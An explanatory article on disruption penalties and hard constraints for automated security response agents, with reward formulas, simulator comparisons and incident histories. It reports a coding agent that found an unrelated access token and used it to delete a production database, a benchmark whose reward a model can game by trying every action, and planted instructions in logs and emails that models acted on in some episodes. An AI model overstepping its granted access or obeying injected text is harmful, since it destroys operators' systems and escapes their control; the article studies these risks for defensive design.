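# Hard action constraints and disruption penalties for automated security response agents

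## How can an automated security response cause an outage?

A security response agent is software that automatically responds to suspected attacks on a computer network. It can cut a machine off from the network, disable a user's account or block traffic to an internet address. Engineers build some of these agents by training a policy in a simulated network, and others by giving a language model access to security tools. The agents can act faster than people, which matters because an intruder can spread through a network before a person has finished reading the alert. But the actions that stop an intruder can also stop ordinary work. For example, an agent that disconnects a healthy database server causes an outage.

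Engineers restrain automated response agents in two ways. They can forbid an action with a rule that the agent cannot override, or they can allow the action but penalise any disruption it causes in the score that the agent learns to maximise. Either method may slow responses and leave some attacks unanswered.

### One incident, from alert to recovery

In an invented but ordinary case, a clerk at a furniture wholesaler opens an email attachment at 09:02, and it installs malware on her laptop. The malware copies her saved passwords and contacts a domain the attacker controls. At 09:10 monitoring software on the laptop raises an alert. The response agent then checks whether any other machine has contacted that domain and whether anyone has logged in as the clerk from an unusual place. It finds a login from abroad at 09:08.

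By 09:12 the agent has isolated the laptop, disabled the clerk's account and blocked the domain for the whole company. These steps, which took two minutes, are called containment. They limit where the attacker can go, but the malware is still on the disk. Recovery takes most of a working day. That afternoon a technician wipes the laptop, reinstalls its software from a clean copy (security staff call this reimaging) and restores the clerk's files from last night's backup. The clerk gets a new password and her account back, and the technician checks that everything works.

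| Action | What it stops | Legitimate work it interrupts |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate a host | The attacker's remote control of the machine, and movement from it to other machines | Everything the machine does over the network, including any service it provides to others |
| Reset a password or revoke sessions | Reuse of a stolen password or login token | The user's open sessions, and scripts that still hold the old password |
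| Disable an account | All use of the account, by anyone | All of the user's work, and every program that logs in with the same account |
| Block a domain | Malware's contact with its control server, and visits to a phishing page | Any legitimate service on the same domain, for everyone behind the filter |
| Reimage or restore a machine | Malware that survives a restart | Use of the machine for hours, and any work since the last backup |

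The disruption depends on the target at least as much as on the action. If an agent isolates the clerk's laptop, one person loses a day of work. Isolating a domain controller, the server that checks logins on a Windows network, can keep a whole company from logging in. Some actions are also harder to reverse than others. Lifting a domain block may take a single command, but wiping a disk can't be undone.

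If the attachment had been harmless and the foreign login had come from the company's own remote-access service, the agent would have done exactly the same thing, and the clerk would have lost a day for nothing. This is false containment, which means containing a target that the attacker never compromised.

In another version of the story, the malware is real, but the clerk's account also runs the program that sends out invoices every night, so disabling it stops both the attacker and the invoices. Here the agent picked the right target but acted too broadly, because revoking the stolen session might have been enough. Both versions are disruptive containment, but they need different fixes. Better detection reduces false containment, but it wouldn't prevent the invoice outage, since an agent with perfect knowledge of the break-in could still have disabled the account.

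Customers of Railway, which hosts other firms' software, faced such a choice in October 2026, when an intruder may have exposed their Google Cloud keys. EconoTimes' *Railway Issues Guidance for Potentially Exposed Google Cloud Keys* (2026) explained that disabling a service account (one that programs use to log in) cuts off access immediately but interrupts every workload that relies on it. Railway advised customers to replace the key and redeploy, which takes more work but need not interrupt every workload at once.

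### Outages on record

On 21 April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee released a routine update, numbered 5958, to the signatures its software uses to recognise malware. One signature wrongly matched svchost.exe, a file Windows needs to run. The false match occurred on machines with Windows XP Service Pack 3, according to *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010), an alert from US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team. The antivirus software quarantined the file, and Microsoft (2010) warned customers that their machines would then restart in a loop. As a rough sign of the scale, Krebs on Security (2010) reported that a thread on McAfee's support forum drew more than 27,000 views on the day it opened.

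Bruneau (2010) pointed out in *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* that companies distributed signatures through a central management tool, which seems to have spread the bad file faster. Recovery was hard because the broken machines had lost their network connection, so the same tool could not deliver the correction. A technician had to reach them some other way.

Fifteen years later, Microsoft caused false security alerts in Entra ID, the service many organisations use to manage their employees' logins. Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* quotes a Microsoft statement that the company discovered a logging mistake on 18 April 2025. It had been storing some users' refresh tokens, the credentials that keep a person signed in, when it should have stored only data about the tokens. Microsoft invalidated the tokens as a precaution. Cyber Security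 News' *Microsoft Addresses Entra ID Token Logging Issue Alerts to Protect Users* reports that this triggered alerts in Entra ID Protection, a separate monitoring feature, warning that the users' credentials might have leaked. The false alerts ran from 04:00 to 09:00 UTC on 20 April, and Microsoft reported no evidence of unauthorised access.

SOCRadar, a security vendor, put the resulting lockouts at a small percentage of users, which could still be a great many people on a service of that size. Some details remain unsettled. In Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation is A Good Way to Start a Saturday Morning* (2025), an administrator's audit log shows the revocation on his account at 05:01 UTC on 19 April, a day before Microsoft's window. The log lists the source of the change as a component named MACE Credential Revocation, which had appeared on his system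 less than a minute earlier. Many administrators blamed that component, and Microsoft gave customers differing explanations, as TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* noted.

The best-timed case is from 2026, and Railway was again the company on the receiving end. On the evening of 19 May Google Cloud suspended Railway's account. Khanduri and De Arkland (2026), in *Incident Report*, Railway's own account of the day, describe the suspension as incorrect. It formed part of an automated sweep, according to TechRadar's *Google Cloud accused of suspending major customer without any warning*, after Google had seen a surge of abuse, particularly cryptocurrency mining, across a large number of accounts. (Railway complained that it had no warning; TechRadar learned that Google had warned affected users.)

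Google lifted the suspension after about nine minutes, but the outage at Railway, which has more than three million users, lasted roughly eight hours. Existing workloads kept running for about fifteen minutes, until stored network routes began to expire. The failure then reached even the workloads that Railway hosted outside Google. Engineers had to restore systems in stages to avoid overloading them. According to webhosting.today (2026), storage returned at 23:54 UTC, computing and networking at 01:30, and customers' deployments at 03:59. TechRadar reported that the outage ended at 06:14, while webhosting.today reported 07:58.

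A disruption penalty for containment should account for the gap between the nine-minute suspension and the eight-hour outage. If a designer penalized an agent only for the minutes a block was in force, the penalty for the Railway suspension would be trivial.

In all three cases the target was harmless, but a response to a real attack can also go wrong. In July 2024, a flood of hostile traffic hit Microsoft's Azure cloud and activated its automatic defences. Microsoft initially found that an error in those defences had "amplified the impact of the attack rather than mitigating it". An outside consultant quoted in The Independent's *Microsoft* said that customers lost some services for up to ten hours.

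McAfee's software matched a fixed signature, and Microsoft attributed the Entra lockouts to a logging mistake and a bulk invalidation of tokens. Neither involved a learned agent. It is not publicly known whether a learned model selected Railway's account. As of November 2026, there seems to be no well-documented public case of a learned security response agent causing an outage, although in tests language models often take containment actions against innocent targets.

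The closest real case involves a coding agent. In April 2026, Cursor, a programming tool running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. According to the founder's account in IBTimes UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems*, the deletion took nine seconds and systems were down for more than 30 hours. The agent had encountered mismatched credentials during a routine task, found an access token stored elsewhere and used it to run the deletion. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* reported that the deletion required no confirmation and that nothing limited what the token could do. The founder, Jer Crane, concluded that "system prompts are advisory, not enforcing". He is an interested party, and other developers suggested that user error played a part, but his conclusion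 is hard to dispute because an instruction in a prompt cannot withhold a permission that the token grants.

The bank outages of November 2026 were of a different kind. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reported that a US senator's office linked them to botched patches for software flaws. AI models were finding such flaws faster, and staff were rushing to fix them.

### What the official guidance recommends

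*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) cautiously favours some automated containment. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in April 2025 as the third revision of SP 800-61, the standard American reference on incident response. The guide suggests that organisations "consider" configuring their tools to quarantine malware, move a compromised machine to an isolated network or halt an infected container. It also suggests that they consider authorising their internet or cloud provider to contain certain attacks on their behalf. More firmly, it recommends letting human responders choose and carry out containment by hand, either instead of the automated measures or alongside them.

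Nelson and colleagues propose that organisations write down criteria for choosing a response in advance. These could include the type of incident, how critical the asset is, how far the attack has progressed and how recoverable the damage would be. They also include the measure's intended duration, since an emergency workaround that must be removed within hours differs from a permanent fix. They want responders to weigh the disruption that recovery work may cause as well. They give no confidence threshold for any of this, such as how sure an agent must be before it isolates a server.

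Earlier and related guidance addressed outages more directly. The previous revision listed service availability among the criteria for choosing a containment strategy, according to a third-party summary, The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-61 5*. NIST's catalogue of security controls, as reproduced in *IR-4 Incident Handling*, includes an option to disable a system automatically, with advice to consider first whether doing so conflicts with the organisation's need to keep operating.

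### States, rewards and three measures

Reinforcement learning, the usual method for training a response agent in simulation, rests on four terms. The state is the condition of the network at a given moment, including which machines the attacker holds. An action is one of the moves open to the agent, such as isolating a particular laptop or waiting. The policy is the rule that turns what the agent observes into a choice of action, often in the form of a probability for each one. The reward is a number that the agent receives after each step. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total of future rewards,

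E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …],

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The agent rarely sees the whole state and has to infer the rest from alerts and logs, so even the best possible policy will sometimes isolate a machine that hasn't been compromised. A language model with tools doesn't have to receive any reward while it works, and its policy is effectively the model plus its instructions.

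A disruption penalty is a negative term in the reward for actions that interrupt legitimate services. The agent will still isolate a server if the expected benefit is large enough. A hard constraint is separate from the reward, so no expected benefit can outweigh it. Engineers can build one as an action mask, which sets the probability of forbidden actions to zero before the agent chooses, or as an allow-list of permitted actions and targets. A shield uses a model of the network to block actions that could lead to a forbidden state. An approval gate holds a proposed action until a person accepts or rejects it. Such rules often apply specifically to protected assets, which are machines or accounts on which the organisation restricts automated action, such as a domain controller.

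Comparing the two families requires three measures. One is the false containment rate, the share of containments that hit uncompromised targets. If 12 of an agent's 60 containments in a month hit healthy machines, its rate is 20%. The rate excludes overly broad actions against compromised targets, as in the example of the clerk's invoices, so a low rate does not prove that an agent causes little disruption.

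Time to containment is the time from the first sign of an attack to the first containment action, measured in minutes or simulation steps. It is easy to confuse with how long an intruder has been inside. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) dates the initial exploit in the October attack on Railway to 07:28 UTC and says engineers noticed the intruder at 13:58. If time to containment is measured from detection, it excludes those six and a half hours, and a faster response agent would not have shortened them.

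Coverage is the share of real attacks on which the agent can execute an effective action without waiting for a person. If 50 attacks occur, and stopping 15 of them requires action on a server, a rule against automated action on servers limits coverage to 35 out of 50, or 70%. A disruption penalty does not reduce coverage, because it forbids nothing, but it lengthens the time to containment. Attacks that the agent never answers have no time to containment, so averaging over only the answered attacks makes an agent that often fails to act look faster than it is.

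## How does a disruption penalty work, and how large should it be?

A disruption penalty puts a price on interrupted work and lets the agent decide whether an action is worth that price. In its simplest form, the reward at each step is

reward = security gain − w × disruption,

where the weight w converts disruption into the same units as the security gain. If a designer measures disruption in hours offline and security in machines kept from the attacker, w is the number of protected machines that one hour offline is worth.

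Without the second term, an agent can easily get a perfect score. *Training Automated Defense Strategies Using Graph-based Cyber Attack Simulations* (2023) points out that a defender whose only goal is to protect its machines could immediately shut off access to the whole system. This would stop the attacker, but it would also keep the staff from working. If w is too large, the agent does best by never acting, even while an attacker takes over the network. Between these extremes, the weight determines how sure the agent must be before it acts.

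### The break-even probability

Suppose an agent estimates that an attacker has compromised a machine with probability p. Containing the machine earns G if the agent is right and costs C if the machine is healthy, while waiting earns nothing. The expected reward for containment is

p × G − (1 − p) × C,

which is positive when

p > C / (G + C).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. Only the ratio of C to G matters, so doubling both changes nothing.

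*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) presents a simulated environment for testing language models as incident responders. Each correct containment action earns 1 point and each false one loses 0.5, so isolating a machine breaks even when the probability p that it is compromised is 0.5/1.5, or one third. At p = 0.4, the expected reward is 0.4 − 0.3 = +0.1. An agent that maximises this reward will therefore isolate some machines that are more likely to be healthy than compromised.

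OpenSec also deducts 0.1 for every step. If the agent could otherwise finish the episode, the expected reward from containment must offset that deduction, which raises the break-even probability to 40%. If the agent would use the step anyway, the deduction doesn't affect the choice, and the break-even probability stays at one third.

Investigating can be better than either choice. At p = 0.5, immediate containment is worth 0.25 minus the step penalty of 0.1, or 0.15. If a single log query could settle the question, the agent could run the query, take the 0.1 penalty for that step, and contain the machine only if it found an intruder. That plan is worth −0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.35, provided the attacker does no damage in the meantime.

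Now suppose the suspect machine is a production server, and isolating it wrongly does 20 times as much harm as isolating it correctly does good. With G = 1 and C = 20, the break-even probability is 20/21, or about 95%. If the designer left the penalty at 0.5, the agent would still isolate the server at p = 0.4, because its expected reward would be 0.1. The company's expected loss would be 11.6.

To make an agent wait until it reaches a chosen confidence q, a designer can also solve the formula for the penalty, which gives C = G × q/(1 − q).

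| Confidence required before containment | Penalty for false containment, as a multiple of G |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 80% | 4 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 99% | 99 |

Setting the penalty from a required confidence level is probably the most practical method, because server operators can more easily say how sure they'd want to be than how many reward points an outage is worth. But it works only if the agent's probabilities are accurate. If an agent claims 95% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a penalty of 19 will not stop it from causing frequent outages.

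If an attacker left alone would do further damage L, that damage should be added to G, which lowers the break-even probability to C/(G + L + C). OpenSec sets L to zero, which Barnes describes as a deliberate choice for an early stage of training. With L = 1, OpenSec's break-even probability would drop from 33% to 20%.

G should be reduced by the disruption that even a correct containment causes, such as the unsent invoices at the furniture wholesaler. If that disruption exceeds the benefit, no level of confidence justifies the action. *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (Kreidl, 2025) shows that defending against an attack can cause more loss than it prevents, even when detection is perfect.

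Some invented numbers illustrate his model. A defensive action costs 0.8 and has an even chance of ending the attack. If it fails, the attack has an even chance of succeeding in that step. A full reset costs 1 and always repairs a successful attack immediately. For an agent that defends at every step, defence costs an average of 1.07 per attack. The agent still needs a reset after a third of attacks, which brings the average total to 1.40. For an agent that waits for the attack to succeed and then resets, the total is 1. This comparison depends on the reset undoing all the harm, and a reset cannot undo the theft of data. The manuscript has also had almost no peer review. A journal rejected the 2010 version because its reviewers thought the model too simple.

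### What published simulators charge

Researchers who train response agents usually take their penalties from a simulator, and simulators disagree widely.

*Developing Optimal Causal Cyber-Defence Agents via Cyber Security Simulation* (2022) introduced Yawning Titan, an abstract network simulator. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) reports that the simulator deducts 10 points for isolating a node, 1 for restoring one and 8 for adding a decoy. It adds half a point for doing nothing. It also deducts 1 point for each compromised node, but only once the attacker holds more than 30% of the network.

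The penalty for isolating a node is ten times the penalty for restoring one. This is odd, given that at the furniture wholesaler isolating the laptop took moments, while wiping and rebuilding it took most of a day. The larger penalty may reflect that an isolated node in Yawning Titan stays cut off until the agent reconnects it. But in the terms that Bates and colleagues list, the agent is penalized for the act of isolating and not for reconnecting, so the penalty is the same whether the node is offline for one step or fifty. They call the values arbitrary and find no clear justification for them.

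*The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense* (2024) argues that an action's penalty should reflect its effect on availability. It also reports that, under Yawning Titan's default settings, the penalty for slightly reducing a node's vulnerability is much smaller than that for making the node safe. Bates and colleagues list a penalty of half a point for both actions. The two works may have used different versions of Yawning Titan, so a paper that uses its penalties should list their values.

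CAGE 2 is the second in a series of public competitions, the Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation. The agent defends a small factory network whose most important machine is an operational server. Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, give the reward at each step as

The agent loses 0.1 points for each user host the attacker holds beyond the first, 1 point for each server the attacker holds, 1 point if the agent restores a machine, and 10 points if the attacker disrupts the operational server.

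The "− 1" in the first bracket excludes the user host where the attacker starts, because the agent cannot evict the attacker from there. The best possible score is zero, which requires that the attacker never spreads and the agent never restores anything. *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* (2025) explains that the restore penalty represents the disruption a restore would cause in a working system.

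With these penalties, one restore is penalized as much as leaving a user host compromised for ten steps or an enterprise server compromised for one step. Ten restores carry the same total penalty as one disruption of the operational server.

CAGE 2 penalizes a restore whether or not the attacker was on the machine, which changes the break-even calculation. The agent always incurs a penalty of 1 and avoids a penalty of B with probability p, so it should restore when p > 1/B. For a user host with n steps left in the episode, B is 0.1n, so the break-even probability is 10/n, or one third with 30 steps left. With ten or fewer steps left, restoring the host can't produce a net gain, however confident the agent is. For an enterprise server, the break-even probability is 1/n, or about 3% with 30 steps left.

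These figures leave out the attacker's next move. An intruder on a user host may go on to a server, so evicting it early is worth more than the host's own penalty. An ideal learner would take that into account, but Bates and colleagues argue that the penalties still bias agents towards restoring servers, even though the attacker has to pass through user hosts to reach them.

The penalty for restoring is also the same for every machine, although the penalty for a compromise is ten times higher on a server than on a user host. Restoring therefore looks most worthwhile on servers, where it would interrupt the most work in a real company. A designer could fix this by scaling the disruption penalty to the machine's importance. *ISSF* (2024) already scales the reward for restoring in a similar way, since a defender who restores a compromised node earns that node's value.

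*NetForge RL* (Jankowski, 2026) penalizes mistakes more directly. In its ransomware scenario, the agent earns 5 points for isolating a compromised host and loses 2 for isolating a clean one. Isolation therefore breaks even when the probability that the host is compromised is 2/7, or 29%, not counting a small penalty for the action itself.

| Environment | Price of disruption | Security side of the reward | Break-even probability |
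|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSec | 0.5 per false containment, up to a cap | +1 per correct containment | 33%, or 40% with the step cost |
| NetForge RL, ransomware | 2 per healthy host isolated | +5 per compromised host isolated | 29% |
| CAGE 2 | 1 per restore, on any machine | −0.1 per step for a user host, −1 for a server, −10 for disruption of the operational server | 10/n for a user host and 1/n for a server, with n steps left |
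| Yawning Titan | 10 per isolation, 1 per restore | −1 per compromised node, once the attacker holds over 30% | Varies with the size and state of the network |

Apart from some CAGE 2 cases late in an episode, these thresholds are far below the 95% that a production server might need. They may be reasonable for laptops, but an agent trained on any of them would have the wrong disruption penalty for controlling a database server.

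A penalty can also account for much of the score without measuring disruption. CAGE 4, a later challenge with several cooperating defenders, still deducts 1 point per restore, although the reward tables in its documentation omit this penalty. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, found that the penalty made up 41.4% of the points lost by KEEP, one of the benchmark's two reference defenders.

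The simulator even penalizes restore requests that it discards because the agent is still busy with an earlier action. H-MARL Expert, the other reference defender, has a check that prevents such requests. When the researchers switched the check off, the defender's score fell by about 146 points per episode. Its actions on the simulated network were identical at every step with and without the check, so the extra penalty was for requests that disrupted nothing. Basing the penalty on how long a machine is actually unavailable would avoid this.

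### Why a finite penalty never rules an action out

However large C is, C/(G + C) stays below 1, so some level of confidence always justifies the action. A penalty 1,000 times the gain still permits containment when the agent is more than about 99.9% confident. Often that's what the company wants, since a server that is visibly encrypting its own files should probably go offline. But the agent acts on its estimate of p, which can be wrong. McAfee's faulty signature matched a healthy Windows file exactly. An agent that treated the match as near-certain proof would have quarantined the file despite a very large penalty.

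A large enough gain can also make the penalty negligible. In NetForge RL's industrial scenarios, the defenders lose 10,000 points if the attacker physically destroys a controller. Suppose that isolating the controller would prevent this, and that a false isolation still lost them 2 points. The agent should then isolate the controller once the probability of such an attack reaches about 0.02%, which means accepting up to roughly 5,000 false isolations for each real attack. A penalty that works tolerably for office ransomware would have almost no effect here.

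An infinite penalty would close the gap, but it would also stop the agent from containing any machine when alerts are noisy. Kreidl considers an infinite penalty for security failures and notes that it rules out every policy with any chance of such a failure. If false containment carried an infinite penalty, the agent could contain a machine only when p was exactly 1, which never happens with noisy alerts.

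Very large rewards and penalties can also interfere with training. In theory, adding a constant to every reward does not change which policy is best. But Bates and colleagues found that it could make a standard version of PPO, a common training algorithm, learn very poorly because the constant inflated the algorithm's estimates of future reward.

Some designers therefore limit the total penalty, but once an agent reaches the cap, further mistakes add no penalty. OpenSec caps its false-containment penalties within each category of action. If the cap for isolating hosts were 1 point, two false isolations would reach it and a third would go unpenalised. The break-even probability would fall from one third to zero, or from 40% to 10% if the per-step penalty is included. An agent that had already isolated two healthy machines would have less reason to be careful with the next one. Barnes acknowledges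 the problem. Since OpenSec doesn't penalise missed attacks either, a model that tries every available action can earn a high reward while taking down legitimate services.

Real disruption often grows in the opposite way. A company can manage without one laptop for a day, but losing ten may stop a whole department. A designer could reflect this by doubling the penalty with each false containment. With G = 1 and penalties of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, the break-even probability would rise from 33% to 50%, 67% and 80%. The agent would not know at the time which containments were false, so the penalty would have to depend on how many machines were already offline.

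### Setting a budget instead of a price

An operations manager may not know what an hour of downtime is worth in reward points but may be able to say that the agent can cause at most two hours a month. A constrained Markov decision process takes this limit as its starting point. (A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of states, actions and rewards that underlies reinforcement learning.) The agent maximises its expected security gain subject to

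E[disruption] ≤ d,

where d is the budget. A common way to solve the problem is to turn the limit back into a penalty. The agent trains on

security gain − λ × disruption,

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, plays the same role as the weight w. The difference is that the training algorithm sets λ. After each batch of simulated months, it might apply the rule

new λ = old λ + 0.1 × (measured disruption − d),

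without letting λ fall below zero. If the budget is two hours and the agent causes five, λ rises by 0.3 and false containment becomes more expensive. If the agent causes only one hour, λ falls by 0.1. The process settles when the agent meets the budget, or when λ reaches zero because the budget no longer matters.

Hammar's work at KTH in Stockholm uses both disruption penalties and budgets. His doctoral thesis, *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (Hammar, 2024), treats response as a control problem where the aim is to stop attacks quickly while keeping services running. *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control* (Hammar and Stadler, 2024) studies attacks on a web service that runs identical copies on several servers so that it can survive the loss of a few.

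A controller on each server uses intrusion alerts to estimate the probability that an attacker has compromised the server. At every step, the controller either waits or replaces the server's software with a fresh copy. Replacement carries a penalty of 1, and waiting on a compromised server carries a penalty of η, a weight that the designer chooses. If only the current step mattered, the controller should replace the software when the probability exceeds 1/η, which is 25% when η = 4. The best threshold is usually lower, since an intruder left in place adds penalties at later steps too.

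Hammar and Stadler prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best policy is to act when the probability of compromise passes a threshold. If the system also replaces software on a fixed schedule, the threshold rises as the next replacement approaches, because the controller can wait for stronger evidence when a clean copy is coming soon anyway.

The budget applies to a separate controller, which decides whether to add servers. This controller keeps the average number of servers as low as possible while ensuring that the service is available for at least a set share of the time. Hammar and Stadler show that the optimal policy can be a mixture of two policies, each of which adds a server when the expected number of healthy servers falls to its own threshold. At each decision, the controller follows one policy with probability κ and the other with probability 1 − κ.

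Their constraint applies to the number of servers, but a containment budget can also lead to random choices. Suppose the budget is two hours of disruption a month, and an agent's alerts produce only two levels of suspicion high enough to consider acting on, 85% and 95%. Acting only on the 95% cases causes one hour of disruption a month, and acting on both causes three, so no fixed threshold uses exactly the budget. If the agent acts on every 95% case and a random half of the 85% cases, the expected disruption is two hours. This policy is optimal in theory, but it is awkward to use because someone may have to explain to a server's owner why the agent isolated that server and left another with identical alerts running.

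A more serious problem is that the budget limits average disruption, not the disruption from each action. An agent that has a 2% chance each month of causing a 100-hour outage, and causes no other disruption, exactly meets a budget of two hours a month. That outage could still take down the company's main database for four days. Bates and colleagues suggest, as future work, training agents under a limit on conditional value at risk, which is the average outcome in the worst few per cent of cases. This would guard against some of these rare disasters, but it still limits an average. Enforcing a rule at every step requires a separate mechanism, such as a shield.

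Hammar and Stadler's own design has such a rule. The service stays correct only if no more than a fixed number of servers are being replaced at once. They leave this limit out of the server controllers' optimisation problem and assume that the surrounding software enforces it.

### Asking a language model to avoid disruption

When the response agent is a language model, an engineer can write in the prompt that the agent should prefer the least disruptive action that would stop the attack. Like a penalty, this instruction makes disruptive actions less likely without forbidding them. Given strong evidence of an attack, the model may still isolate the production server, and that may be the right choice.

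However, the instruction "prefer low-disruption actions" doesn't specify how to weigh disruption against security benefit. A designer can use G and C to calculate the confidence at which an ideal agent would act, but can't calculate it from the instruction. Adding relative values to the prompt might help, for example by stating that a wrongful server isolation is 20 times as bad as a correct one is good. This still wouldn't guarantee that the model estimates the probability well or applies the rule consistently.

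A penalty works through training, by changing the policy before the agent is deployed. A prompt does not change the model's weights and influences its choices only while the instruction is in its input. The two can be combined. A reward used only to grade a model has no effect on its behaviour. Barnes prompted the four commercial models in his main test and did not train them on OpenSec's reward, so their results provide little evidence of how well a penalty of 0.5 works.

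An engineer can change a prompt in minutes, without retraining, and can use it to describe cases that a simple reward would miss. At the wholesaler, the engineer could add a sentence instructing the agent to revoke the clerk's sessions before it considers disabling an account that also sends the invoices.

But the model processes the instruction together with everything else it reads, including text from the attacker. Barnes planted instructions in the logs and emails that the models had to investigate. The most effective instructions were written to fit the context, and models used that planted content in their actions in 15% to 25% of episodes. An attacker can't rewrite a penalty that shaped a policy months earlier, although false signals may still cause that policy to act when it shouldn't.

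## Do disruption penalties make response agents less disruptive?

Disruption penalties can make agents less disruptive, but the measured effects are small and inconsistent. In the closest published comparison, agents restored machines 8% to 31% less often when training penalized restores. In another simulator, agents trained with a restore penalty restored more machines than agents trained on any of three rewards without one. For language models, the direct evidence is little more than one preliminary training run.

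Bates and colleagues ran the most detailed of these experiments. They mainly asked whether simple rewards train better defenders than elaborate ones. Because chance affects the results of training, they repeated the training 25 times for each reward and setting, then tested the resulting agents over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps.

The researchers compared the agents by counting compromised machines and the agents' actions, because each reward has its own scale and comparing rewards would have meant little. For compromised machines, they used the highest number reached during each step, so the count includes a machine that the attacker seizes and the agent restores before the step ends.

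### Restores in CAGE 2

One set of experiments used MiniCAGE, a faster version of CAGE 2 with the same network and rules. The attacker knows part of the network's layout and takes the shortest route to the operational server. The default reward penalizes compromised machines and deducts 1 point for every restore.

Bates and colleagues compared it with three "sparse" rewards, which are zero in most situations and don't penalise restores. The sparse positive reward gives the agent 1 point for each step in which it keeps the attacker from compromising anything beyond the starting area. The sparse negative reward deducts 1 point when the attacker disrupts the operational server. The third combines the two.

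| Reward used in training | Restores per episode | On user hosts | On enterprise servers | On the operational server | Attacker's disruptions of the operational server |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default, 1 point per restore | 85.58 | 16.31 | 57.36 | 11.91 | 0.03 |
| Sparse positive | 66.33 | 62.93 | 3.01 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Sparse positive and negative | 75.18 | 62.86 | 5.18 | 7.15 | 2.56 |
| Sparse negative | 28.60 | 6.67 | 4.76 | 17.17 | 4.93 |

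The agents with the restore penalty restored a machine in about six of every seven steps, and two thirds of those restores were on enterprise servers. The sparse positive agents made 22% fewer restores, 95% of them on user hosts. If restoring a server interrupts ten times as much work as restoring a user host, the agents with the penalty would have caused about seven times as much disruption as the sparse positive agents.

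However, the default agents protected the operational server better. The attacker disrupted it 0.03 times per episode, compared with 0.28 times for the sparse positive agents. In their worst 5% of episodes, the default agents let the attacker hold an average of about two machines at a time, compared with about three for the sparse positive agents. A factory might accept many restores to avoid a shutdown, so it isn't obvious which agents a plant manager should prefer.

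The restore penalty was probably too small, relative to the other penalties, to discourage restores on servers. Under the default reward, the penalties avoided by restoring a server offset the restore penalty after one step, while on a user host this takes ten steps. The attacker gained privileged access to enterprise servers 21.80 times per episode against the default agents and 1.31 times against the sparse positive agents.

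Bates and colleagues suggest that keeping the attacker busy near the operational server may be the best way to protect that server under the default reward. They consider this strategy untenable in a real network. It also loses many points under that reward. The default agents lost about 99 points per episode, and restores, at 1 point each, would account for about 86 of them.

This doesn't show that the penalty caused the extra restores, because the default and sparse positive rewards differ in other ways. The sparse positive reward drops the separate weights for servers and user hosts. It also directly rewards the agent for keeping the attacker among the user hosts, which encourages restores there. The three sparse rewards all lack a restore penalty, yet their agents' restores ranged from 29 to 75 per episode, so other features of a reward can change the number a great deal.

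The sparse negative agents made the fewest restores and let the attacker disrupt the operational server almost five times per episode, so a low restore count can mean a poor defence. The counts also don't give a false containment rate, because they include the type of machine the agent restored but not whether an attacker was on it.

### Adding action prices in Yawning Titan

A second set of experiments comes closer to isolating the penalty's effect. Bates and colleagues used Yawning Titan to simulate networks of 2 to 50 machines connected in a line. The attacker always enters at the same point and acts in 90% of steps, and its actions always succeed. The agent can scan the network, restore a machine or place a decoy.

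The dense negative reward deducts 1 point per step for each compromised machine. A second reward makes the same deduction and also deducts half a point for a restore and a quarter of a point for a decoy. Neither reward penalises scanning. The action penalties are the only relevant difference between the two rewards, so a difference in behaviour should come from them.

Simulators usually make attacker and defender take turns, and the order can change the result. The researchers therefore tested three orders.

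| Who moves first | Restores without prices | Restores with prices | Change | Decoys without prices | Decoys with prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 88.40 | 81.29 | −8% | 11.60 | 18.71 |
| Defender | 59.84 | 41.07 | −31% | 39.96 | 57.96 |
| Random | 89.40 | 80.71 | −10% | 10.59 | 17.94 |

The penalties reduced restores in all three move orders, and the agents mostly placed decoys instead. Decoys are penalized too, so the total penalty fell by less than the drop in restores suggests. When the attacker moved first, the agents with penalties incurred 45.3 points per episode. At the same penalty rates, the agents without penalties would have incurred 47.1, so the reduction was 4%. It was 12% when the defender moved first and 5% when the order was random.

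The published figures conflict on whether the penalties weaken security. In the breakdown by turn order, adding penalties raised the average number of compromised machines from 4.13 to 5.65 when the attacker moved first, from 2.98 to 3.99 when the defender did, and from 11.75 to 13.24 when the order was random. These increases would be a serious drawback. But the three figures for agents with penalties average 7.63, while Bates and colleagues give an overall average of 6.21 for the same agents, slightly better than the 6.29 for agents without penalties.

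The conflict probably comes from a figure for the smallest networks. The breakdown by network size gives an average of 8.73 compromised machines in a network of five, which is impossible. If the correct value were 1.65, the breakdown would average exactly 6.21. A value of 1.65 is plausible because agents without penalties averaged 1.28 in the same network. So the overall average is probably right, which would mean the penalties had almost no average effect on security. The action counts also average over all network sizes and could contain the same error, so the drop of 8% to 31% in restores is approximate.

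The effect on security seems to depend on network size. With 10 machines, agents with penalties had more machines compromised than agents without them in all three turn orders. With 50 machines, they had fewer in all three. When the experiment was repeated with DQN, a different training algorithm, the result for large networks reversed. Agents with penalties had an average of 20.63 of 50 machines compromised, against 11.14 without penalties. In the smaller networks, they did as well or slightly better. There are no action counts for the DQN agents, so it's unclear whether the penalties made these agents restore machines too rarely or the agents learned badly.

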